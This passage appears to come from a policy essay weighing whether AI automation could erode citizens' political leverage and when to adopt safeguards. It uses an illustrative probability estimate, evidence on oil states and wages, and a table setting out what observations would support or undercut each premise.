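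To use invented numbers, suppose there is a one in ten chance that the whole argument is right, and that an effective safeguard has a 50% chance of passing now but would have only a 10% chance once AI had replaced most labour. Acting now rather than waiting would then raise the public's chance of keeping its influence by four percentage points (0.1 × 0.4). That is worth a good deal of money and political effort, since the loss might be permanent. But it wouldn't justify every possible measure, and a badly designed safeguard might achieve nothing.

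The conclusion about timing follows from the premises, but the premises are much less certain. Being economically needed has helped some people win rights, but it was neither enough by itself nor always necessary. The evidence on oil supports the third premise mainly for autocracies. Established democracies may already have the institutions that protected Norway, which would make acting early more urgent for countries without them. The case for acting early against AI-enabled coups is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of why democracy spread, only on the more modest premise that plotters find it harder to seize power when they need other people's help.

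People may also get little warning from their pay. In an illustrative simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that, in 12 industrialised economies, a technology that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. Workers could therefore get richer while losing leverage, and a falling labour share wouldn't by itself show that they were worse off.

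Other observations would be more informative:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments listen because they need citizens | Strikes and refusals to serve win concessions that votes don't | People with votes but little economic power keep winning benefits |
| AI can end that need | AI takes over police, army and civil service jobs in which people could refuse orders | New work keeps most people employed and governments still depend on their taxes |
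| Influence then falls | The most automated democracies restrict protest or cut services sooner than similar countries that could afford them equally well | Elections in those countries change policy as much as before |

Evidence on the final premise would be the most convincing, but it would arrive last, when citizens in the most automated countries might already have lost much of their leverage. Changes in armies and police forces should be visible sooner, because a government can replace soldiers with machines long before it can do without teachers, nurses and builders.
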